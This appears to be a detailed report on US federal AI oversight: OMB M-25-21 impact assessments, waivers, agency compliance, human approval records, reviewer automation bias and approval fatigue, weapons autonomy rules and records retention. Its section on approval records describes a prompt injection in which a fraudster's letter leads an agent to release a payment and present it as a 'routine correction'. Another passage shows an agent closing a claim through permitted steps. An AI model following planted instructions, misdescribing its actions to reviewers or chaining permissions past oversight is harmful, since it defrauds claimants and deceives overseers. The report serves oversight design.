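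The reviewer is less independent than an auditor. A colleague who reports to the same director would qualify, even if that director had sponsored the fraud model. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, but OMB doesn't require an answer to them. If the reviewer writes that seasonal workers often have wage mismatches for innocent reasons, the official can sign without responding, and the assessment will still have all seven parts. That comment could matter a great deal later, because it would prove that the agency knew of the problem before it stopped anyone's payment.

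OMB wants trained, accountable officials to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose someone responsible for the program's results. That person understands the work but probably also wants the launch to go ahead. M-25-21 requires only a signature, so a careful agency also records the signer's position, the date and the version of the document. If the official signs on May 6 and someone rewrites the data section on May 9, before the model goes live on May 11, the final document no longer describes the risk the official accepted.

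### Testing a model the agency cannot inspect

Agencies buy much of their AI, often without getting the source code, the model or the training data. OMB still requires them to test the AI, for instance by querying the service and observing its outputs, or by sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting the results back.

The benefits agency might take 1,000 closed claims in which investigators established the facts, 100 of them fraudulent and 900 honest, and submit them to the vendor's service without the answers. If the model flags 80 of the fraudulent claims and 40 of the honest ones, two-thirds of its flags are right. That figure depends on one in ten test claims being fraudulent. If the real rate is one in a hundred, then out of 10,000 incoming claims the model will flag 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones and about 440 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags will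 be right. In a batch of forty flags, about 34 will be mistakes that Lee has to catch. This is why OMB's request for testing that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" matters.

An agency gets better evidence by querying the service directly than by relying on the vendor's own run, because it sees every output itself. If the vendor has to run the test, the agency should at least withhold the correct answers. OMB encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained a model on the test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The vendor has the test claims after one round, so the next round needs new ones.

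Testing from outside covers only the kinds of claims the agency tried, and it can't establish where the training data came from. For the data's source, part 2 of the assessment depends on what the vendor will disclose. Realistic tests also tend to need real claims, which contain personal information. GAO found in March 2026 that OMB's guidance gives no specific instructions for protecting sensitive data from exposure while agencies evaluate and audit models.

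### Significant modification

A test result applies to one version of a model in one setting. OMB calls a change a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would mislead users, overseers or the people affected. The change can be in the software or in how the agency uses it.

Suppose the benefits agency flags claims that score above 0.9 and then lowers the threshold to 0.7. The old rate of false flags no longer applies, even though the model is the same. Or suppose the agency keeps the threshold at 0.9 but starts holding payments as soon as a claim is flagged, before Lee looks at it. The test results are still accurate, but the assessment is misleading because it was based on a caseworker catching mistakes before they cost anyone money.

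Gradual changes are harder to judge because ten small adjustments may each seem too minor to trigger a reassessment but together produce a very different system. It would be sensible to compare each new version with the last one the agency tested in full, instead of with the previous version. A vendor may also update its model without telling the agency. To detect this, the agency can resubmit a fixed set of claims every month and check whether the proportion flagged has changed.

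Sharing AI between offices raises the same problem. OMB tells agencies to reuse models and assessments of their performance, which saves money and spares small offices from starting over. DHS adopted similar language in a directive that took effect in September 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Bowman warned that a second office may use a model for a different mission, where the original privacy and civil rights analysis doesn't apply. OMB defines a significant change of context or purpose as a significant modification, so the second office can reuse the test report only after checking whether it still applies.

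### Security authorizations and privacy impact assessments

When the AI review starts, an agency may already have two other approvals and be tempted to offer them as proof that it has assessed the AI's risks. One is the authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts the security risk of running a computer system. OMB states that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process and doesn't replace the authorization. An authorization covers a whole system, while M-25-21 applies to the functions that rely on AI. One cloud platform with one authorization could host a translation tool and a fraud model, each of which needs its own assessment. Evidence that the platform is secure doesn't show whether the fraud model flags honest people.

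The two processes are easy to confuse. *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) describes how the National Archives would control a high-impact system. The system's owner would assess the risk, technical and cybersecurity teams would validate it independently, and a senior official would accept the risk in writing. The agency would halt any system that fell out of compliance. The planned validation includes scanning the software for security flaws. Those scans could find a flaw that lets an intruder in, but they could not detect that a model uses health spending as a stand-in for health need, as in the case GAO described. The Archives had no high-impact uses when it published the plan, so these controls were still only planned.

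The other approval is the privacy impact assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires one before an agency develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people. The assessment analyzes how a system collects, stores, shares and manages that information. An old assessment of the claims database might explain that the agency uses wage records to verify eligibility. If the agency later trains a fraud model on the same records, that assessment does not cover the new use.

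OMB has given agencies little help in connecting the two assessments. For its March 2026 report, GAO-26-107681, GAO convened 12 experts, who identified ten privacy risks of AI and 13 challenges in dealing with them. GAO left out three challenges that OMB could not reasonably address and compared the other ten challenges with OMB's guidance. It found that OMB had fully addressed two, workforce skills and the ability to scale up AI with privacy protections, and partly addressed eight. OMB doesn't specify which privacy risks agencies should consider when they update their policies, or how a privacy impact assessment should account for AI. The experts thought agencies might be doing these assessments inconsistently and could deploy AI before they dealt with the privacy issues.

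M-25-21 makes this gap worse. Part 3 of the impact assessment covers effects on the public's privacy, but OMB's definition of AI risk excludes the privacy and confidentiality of a model's training or input data. An agency might reasonably leave those matters to the privacy impact assessment, for which it has no AI guidance. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and issue guidance or share information on the eight challenges. OMB did not comment. GAO studied the guidance but not a sample of agencies' assessments, so its report doesn't establish how often this gap has led to a poor assessment.

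### Pilots and waivers

An agency can lawfully use high-impact AI without completing all seven minimum practices if the use is a pilot or has a waiver. A pilot qualifies only if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead. OMB also requires agencies to track these certifications centrally, let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. The certification is the document to ask for. OMB doesn't set an end date or a cap on the number of people affected, but a certification that includes both is much more convincing.

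DHS has used the word "pilot" loosely. Its January 2026 inventory listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2024. In July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. FedScoop reports that ICE gave no reason and removed all its answers about safeguards, which had previously read "in-progress". The change would make sense if ICE had cut the tool down to a few cameras for a few weeks, but otherwise it only removes the requirements.

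The Small Business Administration may have a similar problem. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for what contracting documents called a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it said it was expanding its work with Palantir, according to FedScoop. If this is the pilot that its inspector general considered high-impact, the expansion makes "limited scale" harder to defend.

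A waiver excuses a specific AI application from one or more practices. The Chief AI Officer must grant it personally, in coordination with other officials, and explain in writing why following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The explanation must rest on a risk assessment specific to that system and context. For example, if the independent review of a model that detects wildfires from camera images would take until the end of the fire season, a waiver could be the safer choice, and the officer could support it with the number of fires the model found early in tests.

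The agency must report a waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. It must also track waivers centrally, recertify each one every year, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency also publishes a summary with the justification, or a statement that it has no active waivers. An auditor can therefore look for the written determination, the risk assessment behind it, the report to OMB, the latest annual certification and the public summary.

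Few agencies seem to have used waivers. The Energy Department, one of the few that had in FedScoop's April 2026 survey, waived the independent review of the search tool at Los Alamos. According to the inventory entry, the Chief AI Officer reported the waiver to OMB, but the entry gives neither of the two permitted grounds. It's hard to see how either would apply, since the review mostly requires a colleague to read the assessment and write comments.

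The new DHS directive allows broader waivers than M-25-21. It lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions, Wilkinson reports. One prohibition bars DHS from using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Bowman said the officer could lift this ban without public notice, an expiration date, or independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the power a loophole, even though each waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Under that condition, a DHS waiver of a minimum practice should still need the written determination, 30-day report and public summary that OMB requires. But M-25-21 has no ban on improper monitoring, so its reporting rules for waivers would not cover a decision to lift the department's own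 ban.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline for bringing high-impact AI into compliance or switching it off. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply, and it listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Veterans Affairs said it had complied. It filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams.

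Other agencies' statements didn't match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its updated inventory showed that the independent review wasn't complete and monitoring protocols were still in development. If the system was in use by then, NASA needed a waiver or had to switch it off. The State Department had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses but gave no information about an appeal process for either. The General Services Administration said it hadn't had to terminate anything, but its inventory didn't sort uses by risk, and an agency can't know whether it should have terminated a high-impact use without first identifying which uses are high-impact.

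DHS and the Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, and Health and Human Services had neither answered nor posted an update. DHS had by then spent more than 50 days in a partial government shutdown, but Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known for a year that the deadline was coming. They had even longer to prepare than that. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that most of the practices resemble those the Biden administration issued in March 2024.

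DHS posted its update in July. FedScoop reports that the update listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and filled in most of the missing answers. Anex-Ries asked what happened with those uses between April and July. DHS may have finished its reviews on time and published them late, or it may have run the systems for three months without finished reviews. The dates on the signed assessments would show which happened, but the public can't see them.

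In the same update, Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact and erased the answers about safeguards that it had already published. It gave no justification. The agency may still have the underlying documents, but the erased answers were the only sign to outsiders that they existed. Anyone who had saved the January version could still ask for the documents by name.

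### A "yes" and an assessment that an outsider can check

OMB doesn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments, so an outsider may have nothing but the inventory entry to go on.

Even a good inventory entry contains much less than an assessment. ICE uses a translation tool, built with Microsoft Azure, in immigration interviews. Bowman called its entry in the July update "what a good disclosure looks like" because it named the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them. He also noted that ICE had used the tool for a year before the public inventory showed it was in use. An entry like this summarizes three of the seven parts of an assessment: the purpose, the data and the potential impacts. The nine high-impact fields don't cover costs or the schedule for reassessment. They show whether an independent review took place but not what the reviewer wrote, and they don't identify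 who accepted the risk.

The most important missing detail for this tool is probably its error rate in each language. An assessment that an outsider could check would state how many interviews the agency tested, in which languages, who judged the translations, and how often a mistake changed the meaning of an answer. A group of professional interpreters could then repeat the test on its own recordings, which it can't do when the testing field contains only a "yes".

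An inventory can be complete and still have this weakness. GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The article adds that the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. Published justifications can also lack detail. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that DHS said ELITE, a Palantir tool, wasn't high-impact because it outputs only standardized addresses and isn't a principal basis for significant decisions. Someone could check the claim about addresses, but the rest repeats OMB's definition.

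Publishing a full assessment of the fraud model might teach people how to avoid a flag, and vendors will object to revealing how their products work. Agencies could black out those passages and still publish the test results and the reviewer's comments. An inspector general can also see the full file. The Small Business Administration agreed with six recommendations, but its inspector general will close them only when managers share evidence that they have carried them out, according to FedScoop.

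### Box-ticking and the signature

Anex-Ries told FedScoop that risk management shouldn't be "a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". But an agency can produce all seven parts without changing anything about the AI. A contractor could write 90 assessments from one template, with the same three risks and the same promise of human oversight, and 90 officials could sign them. The inventory would look the same as if each official had spent a week assessing the risks.

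The signature makes a named person answerable for the approval. When an agency as a whole approves a system, each office can say that another one checked it. An official who signed on May 6 can't easily say that, and an inspector general can ask what that official did about the comment on seasonal workers made two days earlier. An official who knows this question might come has a reason to read the comments before signing.

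The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone ever asks the official about the decision. OMB sets no penalty for accepting a risk carelessly, the public doesn't learn the official's name, and officials change jobs. The signature probably helps most in agencies whose inspector general checks the files, and much less elsewhere.

A review that stopped or changed something would be better evidence. The uses that Labor paused might be examples. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that the tool hadn't helped as ICE intended. If a reviewer's objection led ICE to retire it, the impact assessment should contain that objection. Publishing the objection would do more to answer the complaint that reviews are box-ticking than publishing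 more completed fields.

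## What shows that a person made the decision

By the time an agent puts a hold on claim 5512, people may have approved three different things. An official signed the impact assessment for the fraud system, Lee confirmed that the claim looked fraudulent, and someone, perhaps Lee again, clicked "Allow" on the agent's request to place the hold. If the claimant asks whether a person made the decision, the agency may cite any of these approvals, but only Lee's confirmation comes close to showing that a person did.

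### Three approvals

Risk acceptance applies to a whole system. The signature shows that a named official found the remaining risk tolerable, usually before anyone had filed the claims the system would later flag, so it can't show that anyone looked at claim 5512. One round of approval may cover several systems, because OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

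In a case decision, the AI recommends an action concerning one person, and an official decides whether to take it. The evidence has to show that someone with the authority to decide considered the claimant's file and reached a conclusion about it. Kupor's test for hiring also applies here, so the official's own review has to justify the result.

An action authorization covers one step by an agent, such as a database search, a letter or a payment hold. The evidence has to show exactly what the person allowed, including the claim number and the length of any hold, and that the agent did only that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon Web Services offers two versions in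 its Bedrock Agents product. In one, the user confirms the action that the agent proposed. In the other, the agent hands back control, and the user can change the details or add context first. An agency should record which of these happened, because a caseworker who shortened a hold from thirty days to five clearly did more than approve the agent's proposal.

People can easily mistake an action authorization for a case decision. Lee might allow the hold because the prompt asked only whether the agent could update the payment system, and assume that a colleague had already judged the claim. The colleague might assume that Lee would judge it. The agency then has a genuine authorization for the hold, but nobody decided that the claim was fraudulent.

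### What an approval record must hold

An approval record has to hold a good deal more than the log entry for claim 5512 to show that Lee did anything beyond clicking:

| Part of the record | What it should show for claim 5512 | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Lee was at the keyboard, had taken the training and had the power to stop this payment | Someone else may have used Lee's session |
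| The exact item | The version of the file, the flag, and the action with its amount and duration | The file may have changed after Lee approved |
| What was on screen | The prompt as Lee saw it, the documents Lee opened, and their order | Lee may have opened a document without reading it |
| Time taken | When the item appeared and when Lee decided | Lee may have been at lunch |
| Alternatives | The other choices and the effort each one took | Managers may have discouraged the other choices |
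| Reason | Lee's explanation and the facts behind it | Lee may have pasted the same sentence into forty claims |

A record of what the reviewer saw on screen is especially important when an agent writes its own requests for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on "agent traps", which covers possible attacks that wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Suppose a letter from a fraudster contains hidden instructions to release a held payment. The agent follows them and asks Lee to approve a "routine correction". To see what went wrong, an auditor needs records of both the prompt and the action, because Lee's approval would look reasonable from the prompt alone and reckless from the action alone.

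The order matters because of anchoring bias. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own view, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Lee's agreement is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgment if the software displayed the flag above the wage records. The agency could ask caseworkers to enter a provisional view before the software shows them the flag. This takes longer, so the agency might do it only for a sample of claims.

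Recording the options caseworkers had, and the steps each one required, can explain a suspiciously high rate of confirmed flags. If confirming a flag takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, caseworkers will confirm many flags whether or not they agree with them.

Even with a complete record, an auditor can be more certain that a review didn't happen than that one did. If Lee confirmed the flag two seconds after it appeared and never opened the file, there was no review. If Lee had the file open for ten minutes and wrote that the claimant's two employers reported wages for the same week, Lee probably did review it, and the note is stronger evidence than the ten minutes. An agency doesn't need this much evidence for every approval. Correcting a postal address requires much less than stopping a payment.

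### Whether reviewers catch errors

Most rules on human review assume that reviewers will notice an AI system's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, checked that assumption against existing research. Green collected 41 documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, and sorted them by how they addressed human involvement. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around that restriction by adding a person who only clicks to approve each decision. Fourteen emphasized that officials keep their discretion. The other seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

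None of those seven defined "meaningful", but Green inferred three conditions from them. Reviewers must understand how the algorithm works, be able to overrule it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice. OMB now asks for human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", which is no more specific.

Green concluded that the great majority of the research showed people failing at this kind of oversight. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions overruled algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk. These studies are good reason not to assume that review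 works, though they come from different settings and predate the use of language models in agencies, so a benefits agency can't use them to judge how well its own caseworkers do.

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 finding by Skitka and colleagues that people doing flight tasks cross-checked less when automation was present. The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as Lee would by confirming a mistaken flag. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. Lee's approval record can reveal only commission errors, because nobody asks Lee to approve claims the model didn't flag.

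Later experiments suggest that deference is more selective than this. In one, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, had the same result. But participants tended to follow the advice, whether from an algorithm or a human expert, when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. When the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor this selective pattern.

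*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when they matched the officers' professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. If caseworkers behave the same way, Lee will catch mistaken flags only when they look odd. A caseworker who already suspects seasonal workers of cheating is a poor safeguard against a model that wrongly flags them, so an agency should look at its reviewers' mistakes group by group.

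Agents make the reviewer's job harder because they request approval so often. Users who repeatedly approve prompts to keep an agent going stop paying close attention to them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and others call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell agents, described it as a core vulnerability when the US government's standards institute consulted on agent security. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. These companies benefit if customers accept fewer interruptions, but admitting that a control in their own products becomes less effective with use also goes against their interests.

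*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers first approve by reflex, then disengage, and over time may lose the skills needed to spot a mistake. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

An agency can therefore make review worse by requiring more of it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with one agent that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and another that refers 500. The second reviewer will probably approve a malicious action near the end. To use invented numbers, suppose that ten of an agent's 500 daily actions are harmful. If the agent refers only the riskiest 50, which include eight of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 90 percent of those eight, the agency stops about seven. If the agent refers all 500 and a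 tired reviewer catches 30 percent of the harmful ones, the agency stops three. Whether referring fewer actions is safer depends on how well the software picks the 50 and how fast reviewers tire, and an agency would have to measure both.

### Three measures of real review

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to calculate, and a rate of zero over thousands of claims is a warning sign. But a low rate may mean that the model is good, so the rate means little until the agency knows how often the model is wrong. In the earlier example, where one claim in a hundred was fraudulent, about 34 of every 40 flags were mistakes. If Lee rejects two of the 40, at least 32 honest claimants lose their payments.

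A high override rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Suppose 34 of the forty flags are mistakes, and Lee rejects 34 flags but picks them at random. About five of the six flags that Lee confirms will be mistakes. The judges in Green's survey had override rates that would have looked acceptable on a dashboard.

Time per case is most useful for testing whether a review was possible at all. A caseworker who handles 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. That might be enough time to compare two dates, but not to read a claim, two letters and a wage history. At ten minutes a file, the same caseworker would finish only 48 in a day.

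An average can hide large differences in review time, though. A caseworker who spends five seconds on each of 380 claims and 22 minutes on each of the other 20 also averages about 72 seconds. This could be sensible if the 380 claims were obvious, or it could mean that 380 people got no review. The agency should therefore check how the times are spread and what the caseworker opened. A long time proves very little by itself, because the software can't detect whether the caseworker was reading.

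Planted errors measure how often caseworkers catch wrong flags. The agency takes copies of closed claims that investigators have cleared, marks them as suspicious, and adds them to the ordinary queue without telling caseworkers which ones they are. If caseworkers reject 60 of 200 wrong flags, they catch 30 percent, though some of that result is luck. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 times that gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 36 percent. The agency can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss most of these errors. If they caught 6 of 20, the rate would also be 30 percent, but the same formula would give an interval of about 10 to 50 percent, which is too wide to tell a weak team from a mediocre one.

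If 34 of 40 flags are mistakes and reviewers catch 30 percent of those mistakes, they save about ten honest claimants and stop payments to about 24 others.

The calculation assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. If only four caseworkers handled all 200, the true uncertainty is larger, since one careless person could account for fifty of the results. The planted errors also have to be as plausible as the real mistakes that matter, because an invented wage of $9 million is easy to catch. Caseworkers who know that a test is running may be more careful that month. A caseworker who rejected every flag would catch all 200 errors, so the agency also has to count how many correct flags its caseworkers reject.

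Green would require agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to justify its use in writing, show that their proposed human oversight works in practice, and win public approval of that justification. OMB's requirements are less demanding, but an agency could still run a planted-error test before launch and include the result in the impact assessment. An official asked to accept the risk of the fraud model would probably want to know that reviewers catch three in ten mistakes.

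### Watching the reviewers

Caseworkers have good reasons to dislike this monitoring. Software that records every document they open and how long they take is intrusive, and it creates more copies of claimants' private information. It can also change caseworkers' behavior for the worse. If managers treat any decision made in under two minutes as careless, caseworkers will learn to leave files open for two minutes, which will slow decisions and make the logs look better without making reviews more careful.

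A detailed record of Lee's clicks could also make it easy to blame Lee, who didn't choose the model, the threshold or the quota of 400 claims a day. Green argues that human oversight policies already let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's failures to the people who operate it.

The best reply is to change what the agency records and how it uses those records. Staff can defeat a timer by clicking slowly, but that won't improve their scores on planted errors. The agency can keep an approval record for each stopped payment, since the claimant may need it, but report timing only for whole teams and keep it out of performance reviews. The record should also include the length of the queue and the daily target, which management decides. If the agency wants five minutes of attention for each of 400 claims, it needs 33 hours of staff time, and disciplining Lee won't provide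 that time. Some of the objection still stands, because even a well-run planted-error test deceives the staff a little. An agency that uses one should tell them in advance.

### Batches, standing permissions and fail-safes

A person sometimes approves many items at once. If Lee selects forty flags and clicks "Confirm all", the log may show forty confirmations in the same second. That can be acceptable when the items are alike and the stakes are low, as with forty letters that need the same corrected phone number. Lee is then approving a rule and checking that it fits the items. The record should contain the exact list of items at the moment of the click, so that no others can be treated as approved. It should also show which items Lee sampled and what Lee found.

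Sampling gives less assurance than people often expect. If four of the forty letters are wrong and Lee reads ten at random, Lee has a 30 percent chance of missing all four. For stopped payments, a batch approval is very weak evidence that a person made each decision, because each claimant's facts are different and nobody has considered them.

A standing permission covers a class of future actions. For example, a manager might let the agent look up wage records for any open claim without asking. Agencies will need such permissions because a person can't approve every step of a long task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point in distinguishing three roles for people. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. An agency can combine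 these roles according to the stakes. The agent might search wage records under a standing permission and send routine letters while a supervisor monitors them, but need individual approval for any payment hold.

The evidence for a standing permission is a record of every action the agent took under it and the permission itself, including its scope, limits, end date and the name of whoever granted it. Without the record of actions, nobody can tell whether the agent stayed within the limits. The agency also has to describe the permission honestly. It can tell the claimant that a manager authorized the agent to search wage records, but not that a person approved this search.

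An agent can also produce a result that nobody approved by taking only permitted steps. Suppose it may request documents and may close a claim if the claimant doesn't reply within five days. It sends three requests to an old address, waits, and closes the claim, which is then denied without anyone having decided to deny it. To prevent this, the agency should base permissions on how actions affect people, so that closing a claim requires a case decision regardless of the steps that led to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists other options, such as having a person review the agent's plan before it starts, or having the agent flag actions that it can't undo.

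A fail-safe may have to act before anyone could approve it, as when AI detects a gas leak in a federal laboratory and shuts the valve. OMB still expects human oversight, so someone has to approve the conditions that trigger the shutdown beforehand, and someone has to review afterward whether it was justified. The agency should keep records of both decisions, the test results, and the sensor readings from the moment the valve closed. It should not have an "approved by" field that staff fill with the name of whoever was on duty, because that creates false evidence that a person decided to close the valve.

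Agencies may be tempted to apply this exception too broadly. For example, a fraud system that stops a payment as soon as it flags a claim can look like a safety mechanism, even when the payment isn't due until Friday and a caseworker has time to read the file.

### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. For weapons, OMB refers agencies to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target.

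The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities from the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been a significant step. There is a case for leaving the phrase undefined. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a commander planning a strike on a parked vehicle may have hours, and one fixed standard would suit neither. But without a definition, an auditor has no criterion for judging a particular use of force.

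The directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is easier to check. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So if an operator picks out five tanks on a ridge and the munition chooses which of the five to hit, the operator selected the target. But if the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon selects the target. The log therefore has to record what the operator chose in enough detail to distinguish these two cases.

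The distinction determines who must approve the weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. The Department of Defense tells its acquisition chief to make sure that programs document why an exemption applies, so an auditor can ask for that documentation. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

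These categories are disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons." A Senate panel approved its own rules that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The senior approvals resemble risk acceptance. Before formal development, the officials verify that the design keeps an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that the weapon will break off or prompt the operator for more input if it can't. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon's capabilities and controls, together with training and doctrine, have been shown to let operators exercise judgment. These approvals are evidence of what the weapon allows people to do, but they don't show what judgment anyone exercised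 on a given day. The directive doesn't list what to record for each engagement.

An investigator would want to know what the commander knew about the area, which targets and what period the commander authorized, and whether the operator had a real chance to stop the attack. The last point matters most for supervised weapons, which choose targets themselves while an operator watches. If an operator had four seconds to press a stop button and didn't press it, the log shows that the attack went ahead without an objection, but it doesn't show that a person decided on it.

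## When AI logs must be kept as government records

An approval record can settle a dispute over claim 5512 only if the agency still has it when the claimant complains. The Federal Records Act, the main US law on what agencies must keep, is decades older than the systems that produce these logs. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies guidance on applying the Act to AI. The guidance allows agencies to delete many logs that an auditor could later want.

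### The Federal Records Act test

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and preserve records that adequately document their decisions, procedures and essential transactions, among other things. Recorded information must meet two conditions to be a federal record. First, an agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be appropriate for preservation, either as evidence of what the government did or because the data in it are informative.

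A prompt that a caseworker types at work easily meets the first condition, so most arguments will be about the second. The National Archives concludes that using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. The material's status depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, used it for official business, circulated it, or brought it into an agency system. It also matters whether the agency controls the material and whether it has a business or legal need to keep it. The Archives doesn't explain how to weigh these factors and leaves each determination to the agency.

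Capture in an agency system can affect the first condition too. According to the Archives, an agency doesn't necessarily "receive" information that merely sits on the servers of a service like ChatGPT or Claude. Someone has to download it, or otherwise capture it in an agency system, and use it for official purposes. (Who owns the logs on a vendor's servers depends largely on the contract.)

Software can itself be a record, as when an agency builds a fraud model or pays a contractor to build one. The Act doesn't require the agency to keep the versions it has used of an unmodified commercial product such as Gemini, because that product isn't a record.

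### When an audit trail becomes a record

In the first of two scenarios from the Archives, an employee asks an AI platform about possible topics for a white paper and turns on the audit trail, a feature that saves queries and results, in case the early research proves useful. The assignment then changes. The employee does not use or share the answers or capture them in an agency system, so they are probably not records.

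In the second, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, so it captures that employee's trail for a certain period and investigates. The agency's filing rules put such material in the investigative case file, so the trail becomes a federal record.

The investigation didn't change the entries in the second scenario, but without it they would probably have stayed non-records, because the Archives doesn't consider an audit trail a record merely because the AI system retains it. This is a problem for later investigators, since an agency often has no use for a log until someone complains.

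Suppose the benefits agency deletes its agent's logs after 90 days. The agent holds a payment on March 3. The claimant waits for the money, calls twice, finds a legal aid office and files a complaint on June 20. The agency had already deleted the log on June 1, lawfully if the log was a non-record. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies can insulate their decisions from oversight by failing to create records of their AI interactions. An agency that never investigates its own use of AI would rarely turn an audit trail into a record.

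The benefits agency would still be unwise to treat its agent's logs this way. Both scenarios are about employees using an AI platform, and neither involves a system acting on someone's payment. The trace of the hold on claim 5512 explains an official action. The agency relied on the agent's work when the hold took effect, and it will need the trace if the claimant appeals, so the trace seems to pass the test from the first day. The Archives also requires agencies' policies on AI materials to protect the legal and financial rights of the people their actions affect. But the agency itself decides whether a log is a record, and an outsider might learn of a bad decision only after the log is gone.

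### The Army's approach

A year earlier, the Army's chief information officer had told system owners to keep far more. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), a memorandum of August 26, requires them to identify, secure and retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. The Army says it is concerned that tools that speed up work can also be used to get around records rules, privacy safeguards and freedom of information law on a large scale.

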